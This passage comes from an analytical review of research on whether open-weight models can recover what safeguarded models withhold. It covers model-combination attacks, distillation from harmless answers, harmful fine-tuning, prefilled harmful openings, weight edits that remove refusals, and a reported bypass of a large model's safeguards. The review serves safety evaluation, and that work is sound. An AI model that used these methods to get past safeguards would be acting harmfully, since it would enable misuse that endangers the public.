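There is good evidence that models contain facts they can't produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and collected a thousand answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal state whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the correct answer in a thousand attempts, but the classifier ranked that answer above all the wrong ones once the researchers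 supplied it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage leading up to each fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually complete the passage with it, even if the model failed ordinary questions about it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor could work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, a size that fits on a gaming graphics card when compressed. As the models grew, more of their remaining errors involved facts they had stored but could not recall.

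A safe completion resembles those passages because it also gives the text around missing information, but the resemblance is far from perfect. The models had probably seen the Wikipedia passages in training, whereas a chatbot writes each answer afresh. Hazardous details are also presumably rarer in training data than encyclopedia facts, and the smaller models stored rare facts much less often than popular ones.

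The most dramatic case of a short prompt producing a long output comes from copyright research. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got back a nearly exact copy of the entire 304-page first Harry Potter book. Their program inserted chapter headings, but the model generated the rest. The prompt did little more than identify the book, so almost all the information came from the model's weights.

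That was an extreme case. Most of the 14 models in the study had not memorized most of the 200 books, and small models generally memorized less than large ones. A model with 70 billion parameters is also slightly too big to fit on a gaming graphics card, even when compressed.

An experiment on related facts more closely resembles the situation of someone with a safe completion. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) collected the facts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning about a question, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with its reasoning switched off. Without such facts, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine. Across two sets of 1,000 questions, related facts helped considerably more than meaningless filler of similar length.

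On one set of questions, the model's final answer was correct 41% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was true and 26% of the time when at least one was false. Part of that gap arose because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

An accurate, well-organized safe completion might therefore help a local model recall what the completion leaves out. No one appears to have tested this. In the Gemini experiment, the model generated the facts itself, and a small model might respond differently to an outline written by a stronger one.

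Anyone who tests this by asking the local model for the restaurant's cake recipe with and without the safe answer should also try irrelevant text of the same length. In the same study, the model answered 21% of one set of questions correctly with its reasoning switched off, and 26% when the researchers filled the reasoning space with "Let me think" repeated many times. The extra text apparently gave it more room to compute. Without the added control, an improvement that any text would have produced could be mistaken for the effect of information in the safe answer.

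Helping a model recall facts works much less well for facts it never stored. When Calderon and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning in models built for it, the models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

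## Experiments that pair a safeguarded model with a weaker open one

Someone whose local model lacks a fact can still ask a commercial model other questions. Three research teams have tested whether a safeguarded model's harmless answers help a weaker open model with tasks the safeguarded model refuses. The answers helped in all three cases, sometimes a great deal. But no team gave the weaker model a single safe answer and asked it to restore what was missing, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether a local model can undo a safe answer.

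### Two models that are each safe alone

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, argued that checking models for misuse one at a time, as developers usually do, is not enough. A frontier model refuses harmful requests, and a weak open model complies but does poor work, so neither produces a usable result alone. But many harmful tasks combine a difficult, harmless part with an easy, harmful one. A user could give the difficult part to the frontier model and the easy part to the weak one, without having to trick the frontier model into writing anything harmful.

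The researchers tested four kinds of task: writing code with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets that lower a reader's opinion of a politician. For the code and images, the researchers decided how to divide the work. For the scripts and tweets, the weak model generated related harmless tasks, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the original task given those solutions.

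The researchers compared each pair with each of its models working alone, first with the whole task in one request and then with the model doing every stage itself. They included the staged version in case working in stages was enough to explain the improvement. The table gives each model's better result.

| Task and models | Weak model alone | Frontier model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
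| Flawed code, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

The biggest increase came from a weak model that could hardly do the task. Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run at home, already succeeded on about a quarter of the flawed-code tasks by itself, and Claude's help doubled that. On the hacking scripts, its success rate never exceeded 6.2%, whichever frontier model helped it. Using a stronger model for either half of the pair usually raised the success rate. These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the comparisons are now more informative than the rates.

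The grading was fairly rough. GPT-4 judged whether the code would work and whether it contained the flaw, and some of the researchers admitted that they had trouble checking this without a model's help. GPT-4 also simulated the readers of the tweets, based on accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation. Only the images had human graders, who labelled them without knowing how each one was made. A rise from 3% to 43% is probably too large to be explained by grading errors alone. The rise on hacking scripts is less certain, since it was from 14 successes to 28 out of 130. Jones and colleagues published the work in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

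The flawed-code task closely resembles West and Aydin's value editor. Claude writes a complete, sound program because it hasn't been asked for anything it would withhold. The weak model then adds the harmful part itself by spoiling a working program. A hacking script has to work, and on that task the best pair gained only about 11 percentage points. This is what one would expect if it is easier for a weak model to damage a good answer than to complete an unfinished one, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the reason.

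### Training an open model on harmless answers

In those experiments, the user needs both models for every task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, instead changed the weaker model. They asked a frontier model questions on a subject close to a dangerous one and collected its harmless answers. None of the questions requested anything dangerous, so there was nothing for the frontier model to refuse. They then trained open models on the answers and tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Once trained, an open model works without the frontier model.

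The team started with unaligned versions of the open models, which hardly ever refused, so any improvement had to come from better answers.

The main result is that training recovered about 40% of the performance gap between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. There, GPT-4 learned from the labels of a model at about the level of GPT-2, and on language tasks it typically recovered about half of the gap between them. Kaunismaa and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the strong model does the teaching. They define the performance gap recovered as

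PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is a model's score, W is the weak model before training, F is the same model after training, and S is the strong model without its restrictions. If the weak model scores 2.0, the strong one scores 4.0, and training raises the weak model to 2.8, it has gained 0.8 of a possible 2.0, so the PGR is 40%. The PGR is 0% if the weak model learns nothing, 100% if it catches up with the strong one, and negative if it gets worse.

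The percentage doesn't measure how good the answers are. A weak model that starts at 3.5 and rises to 3.7 has also recovered 40% of the gap to 4.0, though it improved only a quarter as much. If the strong model's answers are wrong, a weak model could recover the whole gap and still be useless.

The team averaged the PGRs from each task, which can also mislead because tasks on which the two models start close together have a lot of influence on the mean. For example, if the gaps on two tasks are 2.0 and 0.2 and training adds 0.2 to each score, the PGRs are 10% and 100%. Their average is 55%, although the model has closed only 18% of the total gap (0.4 of 2.2).

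### Grading the answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues graded the answers in two ways. The first, taken from earlier work, counts how many technical terms from a prepared list appear in an answer. They found that this missed serious errors, such as steps in an impossible order, so they developed a second method, which they call an anchored comparison. A frontier model compares the answer with several reference answers, one part of the task at a time, and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references. The references do not have to be correct, because they only provide a consistent standard.

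The team then checked both methods against the judgment of human experts, who looked at 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and decided which answer in each pair would be more useful to someone attempting the task. The anchored comparison agreed with the experts 88% of the time and the keyword count 75%. Choosing the longer answer agreed 72% of the time, so counting keywords was hardly better than measuring length. The answers came from models of quite different ability, which probably made many pairs easy to rank.

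In another check, the team had a model insert realistic mistakes into good answers. The anchored comparison lowered the score for 50.9% of the mistakes, while the keyword count did so for only 10.5%. The anchored comparison still missed about half of the mistakes, and a single mistake in a technical procedure can make the whole answer fail.

The last check scored published, expert-verified procedures for harmless tasks. On the anchored comparison, these averaged 4.6, well above the answers Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.6) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.8) wrote for the same tasks. On the keyword measure, the verified procedures and Llama's answers both scored about 40%, while Claude's scored 82%. The keyword lists came from AI-written answers, so the keyword score probably reflects in part how much an answer sounds like the model that supplied the keywords. This is a particular problem for an experiment that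 trains one model on another's answers. The anchored comparison is the better guide to how much the open models improved, although neither method can establish how often an answer would work.

### What the training recovered

These are the main results on the anchored comparison. Every percentage is a share of the gap to the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Open model | Answers it was trained on | Gap recovered |
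|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless, from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a different set) | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmful, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |

The team also tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, whose results fell between those of the two Llama models. The smallest model gained the least and one of the two largest gained the most, but four models are too few to establish a trend. When measured by keywords, the 70-billion-parameter Llama recovered 61.5% of the gap, and Gemma had the lowest result at 34.2%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama is the most relevant of the four to a home user because it runs comfortably on a gaming graphics card. It recovered about a quarter of the gap, compared with the 40% in the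 headline.

The ceiling is also uncertain. The team had to bypass Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards to get unrestricted answers. If that lowered the quality of the answers, the real gap was wider and the share recovered was smaller.

Two control experiments tested whether the frontier model was necessary. In one, each open model trained on answers it had written itself, and in the other it trained on textbooks. Both used roughly as much text as the main experiment or more. Neither helped much, and some models got worse. The first control is convincing evidence that training a model on its own answers is not enough. The second is weaker evidence, because the textbooks were at school and undergraduate level and did not consist of questions with detailed answers. Someone with access to specialist literature might do better than this control suggests.

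#### Better teachers and more data

The results improved with each new frontier model the team tried from Anthropic and OpenAI. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap, which was still measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than Claude 4 Opus. On one task, Llama scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An open model whose weights are already public can therefore become more dangerous because a company has released a better commercial model. The developer's risk assessment before the open model's release would not have covered this.

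More data also helped, but performance on some tasks stopped improving after about 500 examples, while on others it was still improving at 10,000. In slides for ICLR 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated that a significant improvement takes about a thousand examples, far more than the single answer a user might take from a safeguarded model to a local one.

#### How much the safeguards helped

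Harmful training data still worked better than harmless data. The team removed anything about the test substances from a set of harmful answers. Llama recovered 50.9% of the gap after training on the remaining answers, against 33.7% after training on a comparable harmless set. The safeguards therefore eliminated about a third of the benefit by withholding harmful answers.

Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that the improvement from a newer frontier model was larger than this, since harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus worked better than harmful ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But they compared harmful and harmless data only with the older model. Harmful answers from Claude 4 Opus might have worked better still, in which case its safeguards would also be preventing some further improvement.

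The team also tried a version of Claude behind strict classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it. The system refused 99.92% of the team's harmless questions. After switching to other harmless questions, the team recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% it recovered with a similar model without the classifiers. The classifiers therefore gave almost no protection against this method, even though they blocked nearly all ordinary questions about the subject, the kind of loss of usefulness that Glukhov and colleagues' theorem predicts.

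The effect fades quickly as the training answers get further from the target subject, which is somewhat better news for developers. Training on answers about biology, for example, recovered only 16.9% of the gap. Those answers were similar in style and length to the ones that worked best, so the open model must have learned more than how to sound like Claude. A developer might be able to restrict a fairly narrow subject instead of a whole science, although the restriction would still affect harmless questions.

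#### Facts or skills

It is not clear whether thousands of answers on a related subject taught the open models new facts, made them better at using facts they already had, or both. Either explanation is consistent with the limit on what rewriting can recover, because all the training answers count as sources here, not just one safe answer. In its slides, the team asks whether the method would work as well in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology. If the models mainly learned a skill, the method would probably work less well there, since a skill can't replace a fact that is missing from both the model and its training data.

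Companies now treat this kind of training as a practical problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an organized attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record a model keeps as it works through a task. OpenAI considers the activity consistent with an effort to train other models, and warns that the reasoning "can reveal information withheld from the final answer". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from that November, discusses the practice as a safety issue. A user who obtained the reasoning behind a safe answer might find the withheld content there, without needing the local model to work it out.

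### Right and wrong answers

Neither of these studies checked the harmful content against known correct answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, came closer by using 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, selected because well-safeguarded models refused them and weak models usually got them wrong. Guessing would get about a quarter right. A 7-billion-parameter open model answered 28% to 33% correctly when it worked through related questions by itself, and 45% to 51% when GPT-5 answered the related questions.

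This is good evidence that GPT-5's harmless answers contained something useful. The small model had extra text in both conditions, so a longer prompt alone can't explain the difference. But the difference amounts to eight or ten questions, and the answer key came from agreement among strong models, not from experts. Multiple choice also makes the task easier, because the small model only has to recognize the missing fact, not produce it.

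The benefit depended heavily on the open model's existing knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B got 68% right alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. The much larger Qwen3-235B got 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, but 85% with help from Google's Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help, but part of that gain came from fewer refusals rather than more knowledge, since it had refused some of the questions when asked directly. As small local models improve, they will need less help with questions at this level, and any remaining benefit from a commercial model will be on harder ones.

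### A direct test

In all of these experiments, the strong model answered several or even thousands of other questions, chosen because the answers might be useful. A safe answer responds to the dangerous question itself, and the model giving it is trained to leave out the harmful details the user requested. This suggests that a single safe answer would help less. But a safe answer is exactly on topic and already organized, whereas the related questions often were not, since a weak model had to generate them.

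Brown and colleagues put the 50 questions directly to GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, and it gave the correct option only 1.3% of the time. They scored these replies but did not give them to the small model. Doing so, and checking whether the small model then did better, would have been close to a direct test of whether safe completions help a weaker model, although a multiple-choice question may not leave much room for a useful safe completion.

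A proper test would put the same questions to the same small model with and without the safe answer. Brown and colleagues' measure of misuse uplift would be suitable for this. It is the share of tasks completed with the strong model's help minus the share the weak model completes alone:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is the set of tasks. The difference is harder to misread than a PGR, because it does not depend on how far ahead the strong model is. The test would also need a third condition, in which the small model gets irrelevant text of the same length, and ideally a fourth with a bare refusal. These invented results show how it might turn out for 100 withheld details:

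| What the small model receives with the question | Details it gets right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Irrelevant text | 33 |
| A bare refusal | 33 |
| A safe completion | 45 |

The raw uplift is 15 details, but the irrelevant text accounts for 3 of them, so the safe completion's content contributed 12. The small model could have supplied 30 details without any commercial model. If an unrestricted frontier model got 93 right, the safe completion would have closed 12 points of a 60-point gap, or 20%. A tester who looked only at the last row might wrongly conclude that the user had recovered 45% of the withheld content from the safe answer.

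The grader should score only the withheld details and check them against a reliable source. A small model that copies a good outline and fills the gaps with nonsense will produce a longer, better-organized answer than it would alone. A judge that rates the whole answer would probably score it higher, even if every added detail was wrong. Recording how often the model gets all the missing details of an answer right would also be useful, since one procedure without errors may be worth more than ten with one error each.

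The small model should be unaligned. An aligned model might answer more often in one condition than in another, as Llama 3.1 405B apparently did, and the tester would mistake compliance for knowledge. An unaligned model can still give wrong answers, however. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) describes lower refusal rates as "necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability", and then tests what unaligned models can do.

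The questions must also be hard enough that the small model does poorly on them alone. Brown and colleagues found that an internet search or an unaligned open model was enough to solve most existing safety tests. On such questions the small model would do well with or without the safe answer, so an uplift near zero would not show whether safe answers help with harder ones.

Researchers could do much of this without any dangerous material. They could instruct a commercial model to withhold certain harmless facts, have a local model fill the gaps in its answers, and check the results against the facts. They could publish all the questions and answers so that anyone could repeat the test. The main weakness is that harmless facts tend to be more common in training data than hazardous details, so a local model would probably fill in more of the gaps than it could in a dangerous procedure.

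## Experiments on whether safety fine-tuning survives changes to the weights

To undo a safe answer, the small model has to be unaligned, both in a test and on a user's own machine. But if the model already contains the withheld content, removing its refusals may let the user get that content without the safe answer. The easier those refusals are to remove, the more keeping the content from the user depends on what information the local model contains.

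Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights. Researchers usually test it by altering an open-weight model and measuring how readily it then complies with harmful requests. Results since 2023 have consistently shown that people can cheaply remove the refusals from a downloaded model, and that they sometimes weaken them without meaning to.

### Losing safety by accident

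Businesses often fine-tune a general model, for example to answer customers in a house style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how this affects the model's refusals. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service without access to the weights.

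The team collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use prohibited by the companies' policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The team then fine-tuned the models on popular collections of harmless examples.

| Harmless training data | Llama 2, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, first collection | 0.3%, 16.1% | 5.5%, 31.8% |
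| General instructions, second collection | 0.6%, 12.1% | 4.5%, 23.9% |
| Questions about images | 0%, 18.8% | Not tested |

(The starting rates vary because each collection comes with its own standing instructions to the model.)

Qi and colleagues suggest that safety may weaken because a model forgets some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or because practice at being helpful works against practice at declining. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those where safety weakened most. More aggressive training settings generally made the loss worse. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data reduced the loss but did not restore the original level of safety.

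Deliberately undoing safety fine-tuning took very little effort. Training on a handful of harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. The same examples raised Llama 2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a larger but still small set raised it to 80.0%. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make the models safe. The altered models also complied with kinds of requests that were not in the new examples, so the training had changed their behavior more generally.

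The team reported its results to OpenAI before publishing them. Because OpenAI runs the fine-tuning itself, it could respond by inspecting customers' data, adding safety examples, or testing the finished model before anyone used it. Meta could do none of these things to the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

Both models are now obsolete, and the GPT-4 grading measured only whether an answer broke the rules, not whether its instructions would work. But later studies on newer models got much the same results.

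### The first few words

A year later, a team with the same lead author proposed a reason why so little training can undo so much. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

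P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer, and h₂, h₃ and so on are the rest. Safety training can reduce the product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second is still 1. Such a model would never start a harmful answer itself, but would always finish one if given its first token.

To find out whether real models are like this, the team compared aligned models with the base models they came from, meaning the versions that had been through pretraining only. Both models read the same request and the same harmful answer up to some position, and each then gave a probability for every possible next token. The gap between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

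D = Σ p_aligned(w) log₂ [p_aligned(w) / p_base(w)]

The sum covers every possible next token w, and D is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens could begin an answer, one starting a refusal and the other a harmful reply. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.1, D is about 2.5 bits. Further into the harmful reply, the aligned model might give one of two possible tokens a probability of 0.6 and the base model might give it 0.5, which makes D only about 0.03 bits.

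The team did this with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, using harmful answers to the 330 requests from the earlier study. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. After those first tokens, the aligned model continued a harmful answer much as a model without safety training would.

The aligned models began nearly all their refusals with the same few words. Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 had no safety training, but when the researchers made it start with a phrase of this kind, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The aligned Llama 2 almost never gave a harmful answer from scratch, but it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first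 five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the two usual stages of post-training. In the supervised stage, people write the refusals the model learns from, and they don't naturally start a refusal halfway through a set of harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so training has almost no harmful text to penalize later in the response.

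This also helps explain the earlier results on fine-tuning. When the team trained the aligned Llama 2 on harmful examples, its output changed most in the first few tokens. Six updates to the weights raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

If safety training is fragile because it is shallow, deeper training should make it sturdier. The team tested this by giving Llama 2 extra training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. As intended, the model then diverged more from the base model at later positions in its answers. It continued a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time after five tokens and 4.5% after 40, and it lost very little of its general helpfulness. But training on harmful examples could still undo its safety, although often less completely than before. Shallow safety training therefore seems to explain much of a model's weakness while it is running, but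 only part of its weakness to changes in its weights.

These measurements are all of models that refuse with a stock opening. Safe completions often start like any other answer, so a model trained to write them presumably has to differ from its base model well beyond the first few tokens. That might make the behaviour harder to remove, but the study predates OpenAI's safe-completion training and does not test this.

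### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Studies of tampering are hard to compare because they have used different models, methods and scores. A model can also look resistant because its testers chose poor settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems by running the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models. The paper appeared at KDD, a major data-mining conference, in August 2026.

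The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so all would run on an ordinary gaming computer. They came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and included both base and post-trained models. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had modified to resist tampering.

Of the nine kinds of tampering, two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, like the accidental cases above, and six fine-tuned it on harmful data. One of those six used several languages, and three, known as jailbreak-tuning, borrowed ideas from jailbreaks. The ninth altered the model's internal state while it ran, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and tampering, an automatic search tried 40 variations, and the researchers kept the most harmful result that passed a check on the model's abilities. This reasonably imitates a real attacker, who can keep trying on a downloaded copy indefinitely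 without anyone noticing.

#### Scoring harm and lost ability

The harm score, from an existing test called StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The published figures are averages over many requests, and a vague answer that complies can get a middling score, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the answers were harmful.

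The researchers measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They accepted a tampered model only if its score fell by no more than a tenth of its original value, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

The limit matters because aggressive tampering can badly damage a model's abilities. When the researchers ignored ability and looked only for the highest harm score, one altered version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. It would have counted as very dangerous on the harm score alone, though it probably could not have helped anyone much. MMLU-Pro was also a decent proxy for other abilities. Models that lost at least a tenth of their score there usually lost as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions.

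#### Which models held up better

None of the 21 models held up well. For each one, at least one kind of tampering produced a harm score above 0.74 without exceeding the limit on lost ability. The table shows some of the results. The average covers the malicious kinds of tampering, and the worst case is the highest score from any of the nine kinds.

| Model | Average after malicious tampering | Worst case |
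|---|---|---|
| Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The post-trained Qwen3 models did somewhat better than the rest. At all four sizes tested, they were generally less harmful than their base versions after the same tampering. From the parts of the score, Hossain and colleagues found that this was because the post-trained models still refused harmful requests more often and gave lower-quality answers when they did comply.

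In the Llama 3 family, by contrast, the post-trained models ended up more harmful than the base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. They refused about as often as the base models but wrote better answers. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter instruction model reached 0.90, one of the highest scores, but it had started at 0.64, so it had little safety to remove.

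The study's most informative comparison is with base models, which have had little or no safety training. Tampering with a base model shows roughly how harmful a model becomes when there is little or none to undo. If safety fine-tuning gave lasting protection, the post-trained version should be much less harmful than the base model after both are tampered with. The post-trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.08 lower for harmfulness on average and 0.04 lower in the worst case, and the post-trained Llama 3 scored no lower. Qwen's small advantage is hard to interpret, because its safety training is not public and post-training changes many other things too.

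The five specially defended models did little better overall. One had a worst-case result 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the original.

#### The kind of tampering and the size of the model

The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar effects. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but the other five kinds averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. A developer who blocked only the best method would therefore gain very little, since an attacker could switch to another that works almost as well. Altering the internal state had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful, but by much less than the malicious kinds.

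Larger models seem to be no safer after harmful fine-tuning. In a smaller set of trials, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama 3. The Qwen result is probably the most relevant here because that model is about the largest that would run at home.

*TamperBench* covers only safeguards that work by refusal, not attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Its harm score also rewards specific and convincing answers, so a wrong answer can easily score high. The score agreed only moderately with three other measures of harm, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. The study is therefore strong evidence that people can make these models comply, but much weaker evidence about whether the answers would be correct.

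### Newer models, agents and a very large model

The models in *TamperBench* are at least a generation old by now, and developers might since have made refusals harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a November comparison of recent open-weight models with their predecessors, found that the newer ones are not uniformly more resistant. (Abliteration means removing refusals by editing a model's weights directly, without ordinary fine-tuning.)

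The weakness extends to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (December 2026) reports that changing the weights of models from four open-weight families cut their refusal rates on harmful tasks from 29–85% to 0–3%, while leaving their general knowledge largely intact. At least one of the models refused fewer than a third of the harmful tasks even before the change.

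In November, FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tested a much larger model, the Chinese open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% after a bypass. The bypass controlled how the model's answer began and did not change its weights, so this is not strictly evidence about tampering. But it fits the finding about the first few words, two years later and in a far more capable model.

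Hardly anyone could run that model at home. Kimi, its developer's brand, describes it as "3T-class", which presumably means about 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.5 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. The result matters more for organizations that own servers and for anyone who rents them.

### Refusing and producing are separate

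A model that stops refusing still has to write the harmful answer, and that appears to depend on different parts of the model than refusal does. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues looked for the weights involved in producing harmful content, as opposed to those that determine whether the model refuses.

The researchers removed weights to learn what they do, much as doctors learn what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after an injury. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, then set the contributing weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They tested the altered models on new harmful requests, using eight methods of getting past refusals, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. The main experiments used post-trained versions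 of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers. An altered model tended to go back to refusing even partway through a harmful answer. When the researchers also removed its ability to refuse, it often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. Removing a similar number of randomly chosen weights did not have this effect.

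Most other abilities survived, but the models followed instructions less well and became too cautious. For example, they refused harmless questions about personal finance more often.

The same weights seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Removing weights that the researchers had identified using only requests about malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights behind different kinds of harm overlapped considerably with one another, but hardly at all with the weights that the models used to answer trivia questions.

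#### What safety training reaches

Orgad and colleagues also tested refusal in the other direction. Removing the weights behind harmful answers left the ability to refuse intact, and removing the weights behind refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. The models could also still recognize a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it after they had largely lost the ability to fulfil it. (To see this, the researchers had to get past the refusals first, because the altered models tended to decline even to discuss such requests.)

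If safety training mainly teaches a model when to refuse, it leaves the model's ability to produce harmful answers intact. Someone tampering with the model then only has to remove the refusals, which may be why small changes are often enough to undo the training.

Safety training appears to change more than refusal. The researchers examined OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from successive stages of its training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, removing the selected weights reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model refuse more, and the effect shrank sharply when the model could not refuse. From preference training onwards, removing them also impaired the model's ability to produce harmful answers. An instruction model from Mistral with no explicit safety training showed no such separation. Safety training therefore seems to gather the weights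 behind harmful answers into a smaller, more distinct group without disabling them.

West and Aydin's argument depends on a similar premise, that alignment turns good and bad into a separate quality inside the model. These results support that premise, at least in models of this size. But the separation can help defenders as well as attackers, since here it allowed the researchers to remove harmful behaviour more cleanly from an aligned model than from an unaligned one.

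Deleting those weights before releasing a model would not be enough to make it safe, because anyone who downloaded it could largely restore its ability to write harmful answers by fine-tuning it. When the researchers fine-tuned the altered models on harmful examples, the models regained most of that ability, so much of the underlying knowledge must still have been there. The researchers describe their work as "insight rather than a deployable defense".

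Deleting the knowledge itself would be harder. The team had separated harmful answers from the models' other abilities, but the same method did not isolate factual knowledge. Recovery after fine-tuning was also sometimes incomplete. Some retrained models produced text structured like harmful instructions but containing nothing a person could act on. A test that only counted refusals would have recorded those answers as successes for the attacker.

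## What an answer is worth once the refusal is gone

An unaligned model that answers every request may still answer most of them wrongly. Research on unaligned models has mostly reported refusal rates, but someone using a local model to fill the gaps in a safe answer also needs what it adds to be correct.

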